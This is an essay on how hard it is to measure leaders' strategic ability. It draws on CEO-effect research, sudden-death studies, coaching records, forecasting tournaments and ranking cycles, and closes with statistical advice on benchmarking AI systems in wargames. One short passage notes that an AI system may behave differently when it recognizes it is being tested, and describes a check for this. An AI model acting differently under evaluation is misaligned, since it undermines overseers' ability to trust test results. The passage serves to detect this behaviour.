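In 2014 Markus Fitza of Texas A&M University argued that most of the CEO effect is an illusion. A small example shows how luck could create one. Suppose a company's return on assets over four years is 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent, in random order. One CEO runs the company for the first two years and another for the last two. The four returns can be split into pairs in three ways.

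| One CEO's years | Other CEO's years | Their averages | Share of variation credited to CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 80% |
| 2 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 20% |
| 2 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 0% |

The three cases are equally likely, so across many such companies the analysis would attribute an average of a third of the variation to CEOs, even though none of them made any difference. The errors can't cancel out because the share attributed to CEOs is never below zero.

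Longer tenures shrink the illusion, since good and bad years have more time to even out. For one company, the average share that luck produces is

(CEOs - 1) / (years - 1)

which is 33 percent when two CEOs serve two years each, 11 percent when they serve five each, and 5 percent when they serve ten.

Fitza tested the idea with data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). Using the actual profits, he found a CEO effect of 17.7 percent. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number but kept everything else the same, including which CEO ran which company and when. Although no CEO could have influenced the random numbers, the measured CEO effect still averaged 13.3 percent over 100 trials. After subtracting what chance could produce, Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly distinguishable from luck.

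Quigley and Graffin repeated the analysis on a similar sample of 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs, with 20,348 yearly results, but left out CEOs who had served only one year. Random numbers now produced a CEO effect of 11.0 percent. The formula for a single company has a close relative for many:

(CEOs - companies) / (yearly results - 1) = (3,627 - 1,399) / 20,347

This also gives 11 percent, which confirms the result of Fitza's simulation. The average CEO in the sample appears in only about six yearly results, and any analysis of such short tenures will attribute some effects of luck to the CEO.

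They object to what he did with the number. The usual remedy for this kind of illusion is adjusted R-squared, which penalizes the explained share for each additional CEO in the model. They also used multilevel modeling, which estimates how widely CEOs differ and attributes to them only differences too large for year-to-year scatter to explain. The table compares the CEO effects from each method.

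| Method | Actual profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's variance decomposition | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's variance decomposition | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same with adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel modeling | 21.8% | 0.1% |

They are right on this point. All the variation in Fitza's simulation was luck, but much of the variation in actual profits comes from lasting differences between industries and companies, so there is less luck that could be mistaken for leadership. In Quigley and Graffin's data, 44 percent of the variation remained unexplained. If all of that was luck that changed every year, it would have added about 6 percentage points to the CEO effect, leaving about 12 of the original 18.

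### Luck that lasts

Real luck often lasts longer than a year. Quigley and Graffin mention a CEO who takes over just as a product developed under their predecessor reaches the market, and Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. Such an event can affect every year of a CEO's tenure. Adjusted R-squared and multilevel modeling can't remove this kind of luck, because its effect looks the same as that of a good or bad CEO.

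Lasting luck inflates the estimated CEO effect even over many CEOs, because variance decomposition squares each CEO's apparent contribution. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge the problem but mistakenly expect it to even out, reasoning that luck hides real talent as often as it creates the appearance of talent. If CEOs truly add 2 points to profits every year, and lasting luck adds or subtracts 3, half of them will appear to add 5 points and half to lose 1. The average is still 2 points, but the average of the squares is (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 instead of 4, so luck more than triples the estimated effect.

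Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2016) that, under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. His original simulation had drawn each year's luck independently. How much of the CEO effect is left after accounting for luck therefore depends on how long luck lasts, which nobody can observe directly.

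In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) try to distinguish the effects of leaders from lasting luck. They leave a company's results in place and shuffle the order of its CEOs, keeping the length of each tenure. If the CEOs really served eight, three and five years, one shuffle might have them serve three, eight and five. They repeat this many times and record how well each shuffled order explains the results. If leaders matter, performance should tend to shift when the leader actually changed, so the real order should fit better than the shuffled ones. If only lasting luck is at work, the shuffled orders should fit about as well as the real one.

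A test on American mayors shows how badly the older methods can fail. The mayor's identity explained 60.8 percent of the variation in employment growth. When the mayors' terms were shuffled at random, it still explained 60.6 percent on average, and adjusting R-squared lowered this only to 52.5 percent. Mayors assigned at random therefore appeared to have about as much influence as those actually in office.

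CEOs did little better in Berry and Fowler's analysis of nine measures for nearly 600 large American companies since 1970. For return on assets, the true CEO histories explained 13.6 percent of the variation, while shuffled histories explained 14.7 percent on average. Only cash holdings passed the usual test of statistical significance, though overhead spending came close. If the nine measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three. Simulations showed that the test would usually have detected a leader effect of 15 percent, but probably not one of 5 percent. It could also miss the effects of CEOs whose decisions improve results only after they leave, because it counts only results from the years each leader served.

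Later studies with the older kind of method still find large effects. In *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) repeated a study by Hambrick and Quigley (2014) that had judged CEOs against the particular conditions they faced rather than long-run averages. They used 33,996 yearly results, seven times as many as the original, and attributed about a third of the variation to CEOs. But the share was smaller where CEOs had served longer. Lasting luck would produce this pattern too, because a run of luck is more likely to end during a long tenure.

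Researchers also disagree about how quickly a CEO makes a difference. *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition”*, which applied machine learning to data from 1999 to 2024, found that a company's finances dominated predictions at first, while the CEO's influence grew until the third year. Quigley and Graffin found nearly the opposite. Their estimate of the CEO effect rose slightly when they compared CEOs with profits one year later, but fell substantially at two and three years. A board that judges a new CEO after twelve months may be judging the previous CEO's work, but these studies don't establish how much longer it should wait.

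### What happens when a chief executive dies

Deaths help in judging CEOs, as they did with the Union captains, because a company's directors do not choose when they happen. *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance* (Gilroy, 2016) reports that when Melvin Gordon, the head of the candy maker Tootsie Roll, died unexpectedly in January 2015, the company's value immediately rose by 7 percent, or about $140 million. Shareholders apparently expected the company to do better under someone else.

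Jenter and colleagues identified 449 American CEOs who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After a sudden death, the company's share price fell by an average of about 1 percent over four days, which could easily have been chance. But the price fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth. Prices tended to fall after the death of a CEO under 59 and to rise after the death of one over 65. The contrast was sharpest for founders, with prices falling by an average of 5.9 percent after the death of a young founder and rising by an average of 7.0 percent after the death of an old one.

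Share prices reflect what shareholders believe, and shareholders may overestimate how much leaders matter. Share-price reactions to CEOs' sudden deaths have grown since the 1950s, according to Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2016) in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, but the public's fascination with star executives has grown too. Jenter and colleagues therefore examined how companies performed after the deaths. Average profitability hardly changed, but it rose at some companies and fell at others by more than usual. Shareholders had also been right more often than chance would explain. Over three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies whose CEO had not died, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

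This is better evidence that some CEOs matter than any variance decomposition. But it measures the difference between a CEO and the likely successor, and part of that difference may come from how well each person fits the company rather than from general ability. For example, an old founder who has stayed too long may once have been the right person for the job.

The study of sudden deaths covered different companies from Berry and Fowler's study of shuffled histories, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. After sudden deaths, the share price fell by an average of 6.7 percent in the smallest third of companies and rose by 1.6 percent in the largest third. Berry and Fowler studied major corporations. Keller and colleagues also found a smaller CEO effect in larger companies. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public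 firms?*, found a larger effect in private Swedish companies than in listed ones, even after matching them by size and industry. Most plausibly, CEOs differ enough to matter in many companies, but in a large, established corporation the difference is usually too small to distinguish from luck.

The CEO's freedom to act probably also matters. Diamond compares a perfume company, whose head can launch products and change prices in a fast-moving market, with a public utility, whose prices and returns the government may regulate. The same person could have a large effect at the perfume company and almost none at the utility. An army has the same problem when it compares a general who planned her own campaign with one who carried out detailed orders.

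None of these studies isolates the effect of strategy. A CEO can raise profits by outthinking competitors, but also by cutting waste, hiring well or paying attention. *Do CEOs Matter*, a study of Danish companies, found that profitability, investment and sales growth fell after the death of a CEO's close relative, such as a child. Deaths in board members' families had no such effect. The grieving CEOs presumably knew as much about their markets as before, so the decline suggests that much of a leader's contribution is daily effort and attention.

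### How long a record has to be

Sports coaches face an opponent who is trying to beat them, compete dozens of times under the same rules, and often move between teams. Using their shuffling test, Berry and Fowler found clear leader effects among coaches. Coaches account for roughly 21 percent of the season-to-season variation in a team's wins in American professional football and 30 percent in professional basketball. Teams often fire coaches after losing, which could distort the test, but simulations suggested the distortion was small.

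Strategy may explain some of this. In baseball, managers had more effect on the runs their team allowed than on the runs it scored. Berry and Fowler suggest that this is because defense involves more strategic decisions, such as when to replace a tired pitcher. But football coaches also had a large effect on fumbles and penalties, which probably depend more on discipline and practice than on strategy.

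It is much easier to know that coaches matter in general than to know which ones are good. The best first season by any coach in the National Football League was Adam Walsh's with the Rams in 1945. When the researchers simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally able, 62 percent of the leagues produced at least one first season as good as his. The correct comparison is with the luckiest coach in each simulated league, because Walsh was singled out for his exceptional result. He had a mediocre second season and never coached professionally again.

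No coach's record could be distinguished from luck, at the usual standard of statistical significance, in fewer than five seasons. Paul Brown of Cleveland stood out after five. Only 5 of 10,000 leagues simulated by luck alone contained a coach who did as well for as long as Bill Belichick did in his 17 seasons with New England.

Over five seasons, a football coach's team plays more than fifty games, with known scores, against opponents of known strength. A US Army battalion commander usually has about two years in the job and may never fight a battle, so a board looking for evidence of how she deals with an opponent has to rely on exercises or on how she explained her decisions at the time. A CEO may serve longer but makes only a few large strategic decisions, and the company may not profit from one of them until a successor has taken over.

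## Why strategic ability is hard to measure

A battalion commander could spend her entire two-year command fighting mock battles and still not fight enough for her wins and losses to show how good she is. This shortage of contests affects every method of assessment. Armies and companies also share problems that more contests wouldn't solve.

### Too few contests

Suppose that an average colonel wins half of her battles against a certain opponent, and a general wants to know whether one particular colonel differs from the average. He accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly concluding that an average colonel is unusual. He also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a colonel who really wins 60 percent of the time. The number of battles he has to watch is

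n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 - 0.5))²

or about 194. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance, while the square roots measure how much luck scatters the results. A colonel who wins 80 percent of her battles would stand out after about 20, but one who wins 55 percent would need about 780.

No brigade in the seven-brigade study could have won more than twelve missions per rotation. At that rate, a brigade would need more than 16 rotations to fight 194 battles, or about 24 years if it visited Fort Irwin every 18 months.

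A colonel who wins six of twelve battles might have a true win rate anywhere from 22 to 78 percent, because the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. To pass the general's test, she would have to win at least ten. A colonel who wins 60 percent of the time would pass in only about one rotation in twelve, and about 2 percent of average colonels would pass by luck. Comparing two colonels is harder still, because luck affects both records. Telling a colonel who wins 60 percent of the time from one who wins 50 percent would take about 390 battles each.

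Few people would guess that so many cases are required. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1969 experiment in which statistics experts, including two textbook authors, judged how many cases various studies needed. They relied on intuition and got it wrong, although they knew how to calculate the answer.

The calculation also assumes that the battles are independent, like separate tosses of a coin, and missions in one rotation are not. The brigade fights them all with the same staff and the same broken vehicles, in the same two weeks of weather, against an opposing force that the center may have weakened for its benefit. A bad night before one battle leaves tired soldiers for the next. If r is the correlation between missions that such shared conditions produce, then n missions contain about as much information as

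n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at an invented but modest 0.2, twelve missions are worth fewer than four. Even a thousand missions in the same rotation would be worth no more than five, so a second rotation under different conditions tells an assessor far more than extra days in the first. The colonel also learns as she goes, which is the purpose of the rotation, so she may not have a single win rate to estimate.

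### Why a ranking can depend on the opponents

Even with unlimited battles, an assessor might not be able to rank commanders. For example, three commanders might fight one another over two valleys. Alvarez attacks at once, before her enemy is ready. Bennett spends the first day on dummy positions and false radio traffic to draw the enemy's reserves into the wrong valley. Cho digs in and waits. Alvarez usually beats Bennett because she arrives before his deception is ready. Bennett usually beats Cho, who sits still long enough to be fooled. Cho usually beats Alvarez, whose hasty attack fails against his defenses.

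In this example, the favorite wins 70 percent of the time in each pairing, and a commander wins half the time against someone who fights the same way. The table shows how often each commander wins against different groups of opponents. In the last three rows, 60 percent of the opponents fight in the named style and 20 percent in each of the other two.

| Opponents | Alvarez | Bennett | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
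| Equal mix of styles | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly quick attackers | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| Mostly deceivers | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| Mostly defenders | 42% | 58% | 50% |

Each commander comes first against one group and last against another. The three rankings contradict one another even though the scoring is correct, and more battles would only make each ranking more precise. A training center whose opposing force specializes in deception would promote Alvarez, but she would be the worst of the three to send against a well-prepared defender.

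Game theorists call such a cycle non-transitive. A rating system can't represent it, because it gives each player one number. The Elo system used in chess estimates the chance that player A beats player B as

1 / (1 + e^(-k × (A's rating - B's rating)))

where k is a positive constant. To make Alvarez the favorite against Bennett, her rating must be higher than his. Bennett's must likewise be higher than Cho's, and Cho's higher than Alvarez's, which is impossible.

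*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. When all opponents counted equally in the average, rock came first. When most opponents played something close to paper, scissors came first. A player who mixed the three moves in proportions that no opponent could exploit came third out of four under the equal average. A commander who varies her methods so that nobody can prepare for her might get a similarly mediocre score, though unpredictability is a large part of strategic competence. The paper's proposed rating ties all four players. Applied to test results for language models from 2024, it placed four models joint first because they excelled at different tasks.

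In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) found that cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, became stronger as players became more predictable, each favoring one move.

Rankings can still be meaningful when there are cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) analyzed nine games and found that strong players beat weak ones whatever their styles, while players of similar strength may have lopsided records against each other. Cycles were most common among middling strategies and rarer among the best and the worst, hence the spinning top in the title. The researchers also proved that the board game Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but most of these are so aimless that no person would play them.

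Earlier evidence that strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, came from computer programs. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) found the same pattern in databases of over a billion games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are. If war resembles chess in this respect, an army can tell an excellent commander from a hopeless one but will struggle to rank the many in between, whom a selection board has to separate. Ranking may be harder in war than in chess even among the best, because commanders hide their plans while chess players see the whole board. A commander choosing between two valleys, for example, has no plan that is best against every plan the enemy might have made. Assessors can at least test each commander against several kinds of opponent and report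 the results separately.

### Why experienced judges may not improve

A general who has watched hundreds of officers might say he can recognize a good strategist. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein spent several years working out when to believe such claims. Kahneman had seen his own confident forecasts fail in the Israeli army. Klein admired expert intuition and had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and acted if it seemed to work. The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

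Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could notice and later events. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A neonatal intensive care nurse can meet both conditions, because a newborn with an infection shows early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock trader can't meet the first, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price.

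Strategy meets the first condition only in part. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare and poker as highly valid but uncertain environments, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. But they say long-term political forecasts have practically no validity. To illustrate, they ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A strategist has to judge both how an enemy division will react tomorrow and whether an alliance will survive for five years, and experience can teach her much more about the division than about the alliance.

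The second condition is harder to meet. The commander of a resident opposing force fights every month and learns the same day what went wrong, so his intuitions about battles on that ground are probably excellent. A general may plan only one major campaign in her life and argue about its results for the rest of it. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job but not others, and don't know which are which. A general who has earned his confidence in battles may carry it into decisions about war aims, where he has had almost no practice.

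The people who judge strategists have even worse conditions for learning. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one, so people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early 20th-century New York doctor who was famous for identifying typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast, and was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

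A selection board can go wrong in similar ways. Its members see only how the officers they chose perform, so range restriction misleads them as well as the statisticians. These officers may get the best mentors and postings, so their later success seems to confirm the choice, as the typhoid cases seemed to confirm the doctor's forecasts. The pool of applicants may also change without the board noticing. And a board that had a bad experience with one daring commander may stop choosing daring commanders, and so never find out whether the first was an exception. Hogarth and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. More years on the board wouldn't correct these errors, because the members would still be missing the same evidence.

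Research on other professions also suggests that strategic ability is hard to judge. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein describe found real expertise among chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges but poor performance among intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. In 136 comparisons of clinical judgment with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology, the formulas did better in about half and the experts in only eight. But an army can't easily replace its boards with a formula, because it lacks the many similar cases and the reliable criterion for strategic ability that it would need to build one.

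### What forecasting tournaments showed

Political forecasting once seemed just as hopeless. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published the results of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on subjects such as wars and economic growth. Many readers concluded that the experts had done no better than guessing. Kahneman and Klein go further and argue that the task is impossible, because highly educated specialists did no better at long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

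In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reply that the study gave the experts little reason to excel. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part. From 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a real competition between five research teams, with more than 200 questions on topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Zimbabwe.

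The organizers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 75 percent chance of happening and a 25 percent chance of not happening gets (1 - 0.75)² + (0 - 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. She does best on average by stating the probabilities she believes, and because she must give numbers, she can't avoid being judged by using a vague word like "might."

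The team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. More important for measuring ability, some individuals were consistently better forecasters than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time" in more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they revised their forecasts more often.

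Each year the researchers moved the top 2 percent of forecasters into elite groups of "superforecasters." If luck had put them on top, their scores should have slipped back toward the average the next year. Instead, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. This is good evidence of skill, but it probably overstates how much skill they had at the start, because they received special treatment after being chosen, as officers selected by a board do. Working in teams made ordinary forecasters about 10 percent more accurate, and the superforecasters had the best teammates. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned experiments to find out how the superforecasters would have done without the label.

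The two sets of results are compatible. Tetlock's early questions looked up to five years ahead, while each season of the tournament lasted about nine months. Skill was detectable when there were many questions, the answers came soon, and everyone agreed beforehand on how to score them. The number of events was also close to the 194 contests the general would need to identify a colonel who wins 60 percent of the time.

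But forecasting is only part of strategic competence. The superforecasters watched events from outside, and no foreign leader changed his plans to make them wrong. A commander has to act on her forecast against an enemy who may anticipate it. Still, an assessor could ask her during a battle to state her expectations as probabilities, then score them in the same way. A dozen battles could yield a few hundred scored forecasts. Forecasts from the same battle would not be independent, so they would provide less information than the same number of tournament questions, but more than twelve wins and losses.

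### When nobody agrees on what success was

Strategy often lacks the undisputed answers that forecasting tournaments have. A commander can win a battle that leaves her too weak for the next one, and a war can look won when a capital falls and lost five years later. Whether assessors judge a strategy a success therefore depends on when they look and which aims they count.

Two reasonable assessors could disagree about the British general Archibald Wavell. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, recount that he captured more than 100,000 Italian soldiers in North Africa in the winter of 1940-41. Prime Minister Churchill then pressed him to attack Erwin Rommel's German forces. Wavell delayed, warned that the condition of his tanks would put him at a disadvantage, and finally attacked in June 1941. The attack failed, and Churchill replaced him. An assessor who looks at the result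 will mark Wavell down, while one who looks at the warning will note that he predicted the problem but might also ask why he went ahead.

Assessors find it even harder to credit a commander who succeeds by avoiding a fight. After his defeat at El Alamein in 1942, Rommel disobeyed Hitler's order not to retreat and saved his army from imminent destruction. To judge the retreat, an assessor has to estimate what would have happened if Rommel had stayed.

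How much a ruler can learn about a general's competence from seeing him hold back depends on how often conditions favor attack. Suppose a competent general always knows whether they do, while an incompetent one decides by coin toss. If conditions favor attack half the time, both hold back half the time, so the ruler learns nothing from seeing a general do so. If conditions favor attack 80 percent of the time, a competent general holds back 20 percent of the time and an incompetent one still does so 50 percent of the time. A ruler who initially thought the general equally likely to be competent or incompetent should then lower his estimate of the chance that the general is competent from 50 percent to about 29 percent. But the ruler usually doesn't know how often conditions have favored attack, and he employs a general partly because the general is better placed to judge them.

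### How the fear of removal changes what generals do

Kedziora and Stone built a formal model of this problem. A ruler has one general in command and another available to replace him. Each is either competent or incompetent, and nobody, including the generals, knows which. In each of two rounds, conditions favor either attack or defense, and the general in command gets a private signal about which. The signal is always right if he is competent and random if he is not.

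The general then attacks or holds his position. Holding keeps things as they are. Attacking is a gamble that improves the situation on average only when conditions favor it. After the first round, the ruler sees whether the general attacked and how the battle went, but not the signal, and then decides whether to keep him. The general cares about the war, keeping his command, and what happens to him if he is removed.

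The ruler would like to promise to keep a general who sensibly holds back, but the promise isn't believable, because when the time comes the ruler will prefer whichever general seems more likely to be competent. How the general responds depends on how severely he would be punished if removed.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Through its effect on the war, an attack is worth 2 points to the general if his signal is good and -2 if it is bad. He loses his command after 30 percent of attacks on a good signal and 70 percent of attacks on a bad one. If he holds back, he keeps his command if the ruler rates him above his replacement and loses it if below.

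| Cost of removal | Rated above his replacement | Rated below his replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Follows his signal | Follows his signal |
| 20 points | Never attacks | Always attacks |

If removal carries a 20-point penalty, a general with a good reputation gets 2 - 0.3 × 20 = -4 for attacking on a good signal and 0 for holding, so he holds and misses the opportunity. A general with a poor reputation gets -20 for holding and -2 - 0.7 × 20 = -16 for attacking on a bad signal, so he launches an attack he expects to fail. If the penalty is only 3 points, both generals do better by following the signal in every case. Dismissal therefore distorts their decisions only when a severe penalty follows it, such as prison or execution, which Kedziora and Stone associate with autocracies.

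If a ruler sets the stakes so high that a general ignores his signal about whether to attack, the ruler's ability to measure competence suffers more than the war effort does. The general acts the same way whether he is competent or not. If he never attacks, there is no battle to judge, and if he always attacks, victory shows only that conditions happened to be favorable.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Kedziora and Stone illustrate it with Hitler's generals, several of whom he dismissed for withdrawing or asking to withdraw. One, Hans von Sponeck, was imprisoned after a failed attack and later executed. But in most of these cases Hitler gave direct orders to attack or stand fast, so the cases show generals obeying orders rather than gambling to save themselves. Kedziora and Stone also concede that Rommel doesn't fit, since he took great risks and repeatedly disobeyed without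 punishment. Wavell fits better because he resisted attacking even though his resistance endangered his post, but he eventually attacked.

The logic may also apply to mock battles, where the penalty for losing is milder. The effect depends on how much losing her post matters to a commander compared with her other concerns. In a real war, those include the country and her soldiers' lives, but losing a mock battle at Fort Irwin does the country no harm, so even a modest threat to her career could outweigh her judgment. If so, colonels with excellent records are likely to fight too cautiously when the result counts toward promotion, while those who expect to be passed over are likely to gamble. An army could test this by truthfully telling a random half of its visiting commanders that nobody outside the training center will learn their results, then comparing how often each half attacks when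 the observers think it should.

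## Which of these practices could be adapted for AI systems

An army can test an AI system's defensive planning in ways it could not test a colonel's. It can run the same simulated battle a hundred times, with the same soldiers, fuel and weather, and erase the system's memory between runs. It can also give a second system identical staff and equipment, then have the two switch sides so that each attacks the position it just defended. Human commanders are hard to judge by results largely because they inherit different organizations and circumstances, and a tester can hold both constant for AI systems.

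Advance knowledge of the test is a bigger problem with AI systems than with officers. A colonel might hear about a scenario from a friend who played it last month, but a language model's training data may include the scenario, the rulebook and several published critiques of the best solution. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a program that generates new two-player games of betting and bluffing. They rejected games that were too long or favored one seat, kept 2,000 out of 12,351, and chose 50 for a tournament between twelve models. A model can't have memorized the solution to a game that didn't exist when it was trained, though general knowledge of bluffing still helps, as it should.

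An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. People do this too, as Van Riper may have done with the Millennium Challenge schedule. Testers could check for this by presenting the same position twice, once as an obvious wargame and once as routine staff work, and comparing the plans.

Results for AI systems also go out of date quickly. A system may have a successor before anyone publishes its scores, whereas a colonel may serve for another ten years after an assessment. Shadarevian and colleagues ran most of their tournament in April and May 2026 and added three newer models in September. Each played only three to five of the other models, so its rating is less certain.

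A test result applies to a particular version of an AI system with particular settings, because performance also depends on the system's instructions, its software tools and how much computing it may use for each decision. Shadarevian and colleagues compared variants with more and less reasoning in four model families. The variant with more reasoning won more chips in all four, though the gain was clearly larger than chance in only one.

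### A standing opponent that stays the same

The opposing force at Fort Irwin kept changing, so two brigades rarely fought quite the same enemy, but a software opponent stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy and can run it.

An early attempt shows that keeping the opponent constant is not enough. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built around a Chinese language model against scripted opponents in 16 scenarios on MiaoSuan, a wargaming platform. On average, the agent won 19 percent of its battles against the red side's script and 63 percent against the blue side's. In one scenario it lost every battle against red and won every battle against blue. It did better against blue in 14 of the 16 scenarios, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The red script may have been better, or red may have had the easier job, but these figures can't show which. A tester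 who had run only one side would have judged the same agent either poor or fairly good. These scores are for a 2025 agent and don't show what AI systems can do now, but results can still depend on which side an agent plays.

A newer test, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model as the standing opponent. It simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and a fixed background model, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, runs the other five firms. Of eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, an average of $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about $2,100, so three runs are too few to tell which is better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also trading with copies of itself, which may have made the other firms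 easier to predict. A sound version would use several background models, and Sugiura and colleagues have begun to try others.

A fixed opponent also becomes easier to beat as people learn its habits. Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for 20 of their games, then had other models play against these strategies. On five games small enough to solve exactly, GPT-5.4 got about 81 percent of the way from the worst possible reply to the best when the strategy was hidden, and essentially all the way when it could read the strategy in advance. Once a standing opponent is public, a high score may show only that the developers studied it. Testers therefore need several opponents with different styles and should keep some of them secret. They also need to keep old opponents to compare one version with the next, and add new ones so that the test still resembles the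 enemy.

### Two systems and one hundred positions

Suppose an army wants to compare two AI systems, Ash and Birch, by having them fight an opposing force that doesn't change between battles. The army prepares 100 starting positions. From each position, each system fights once as defender and once as attacker, for a total of 400 battles.

A side earns up to 100 points in each battle for the ground it holds and the soldiers it has left, so a victory with heavy losses scores less than one with light losses. Counting only wins can mislead. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) found a pattern of Pyrrhic victories in battles between language models, and *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating old mistakes about attrition. A system's score for a position is its average over two battles, one from each side, so neither system benefits if one side is easier.

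Some positions are much harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across positions. If Ash fought from one set of 100 positions and Birch from a different set, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

√((20² + 20²) / 100) ≈ 2.8 points

Ash could easily lead by 4 points just because it drew easier positions. When both fight from the same positions, a hard one lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference. If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to

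√((20² + 20² - 2 × 0.8 × 20 × 20) / 100) ≈ 1.3 points

A 4-point lead is now about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Without pairing, the army would need to test each system on 500 positions to get the same precision. The gain depends on how closely the two systems' scores are correlated across positions. If the positions that are hard for Ash were no harder than average for Birch, pairing would not improve precision.

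Fighting only five positions 20 times each from both sides would also make 400 battles, and restarting makes this easy, but it would provide far less evidence than spreading the battles across more positions. The gap between Ash and Birch varies from position to position, partly because of luck, such as which scout happens to look up at the right moment, and partly because Ash may really be better at defending rivers and Birch at defending towns. Replaying a river position averages out the luck but not the second kind of variation, because the river stays the same.

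The numbers above imply a variance of 160 for the gap at a single position. Suppose that 100 of this comes from real differences between positions and 60 from luck. With k positions and m replays of each, the standard error is

√((100 + 60 / m) / k)

| Positions | Replays of each | Total battles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 400 | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 5 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 20 | 400 | 4.5 points |

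Even a million replays of the five positions would leave the error at about 4.5 points. An analyst who mistakenly treated the 100 pairs of results as independent would report an error of about 1.2 points and could name a winner with too much confidence. Replaying five positions 20 times each gives only about as much precision as fighting eight positions once each. If the systems and the opponent always made the same choices and the simulation had no randomness, all 20 replays of a position would be identical.

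The army should also use positions that differ in terrain, mission, the size of the forces and what each side knows. A hundred versions of the two valleys that differ only in where the supply trucks are parked would test little more than one version would.

Evaluators comparing two AI systems in a simulated battle can further reduce the effect of luck by giving both systems the same random events, but this is hard to do. If one system sends out an extra patrol and the simulation rolls dice for it, every later roll may shift, and the two battles may then have different weather. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) solves a similar problem in a business simulation by giving each part of the simulated world its own stream of random numbers, so that extra activity in one part doesn't change the random events in the others.

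Shadarevian and colleagues used pairing with models that played each other directly. Each model played once in each seat with the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance events, which produced 20,206 pairs of deals. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be sure of. The published margins of error come from resampling the deals, so they don't fully show how the ranking might change with other games. The researchers checked this separately by ranking the models on random sets of only 12 games, and the typical correlation with the full ranking was .94.

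A direct match between Ash and Birch would take only 200 battles, but the army would learn nothing from it about how either does against a third opponent. Skill can be non-transitive, so repeating the paired test against several kinds of opposing force is safer.

### Free play when nobody has to wait

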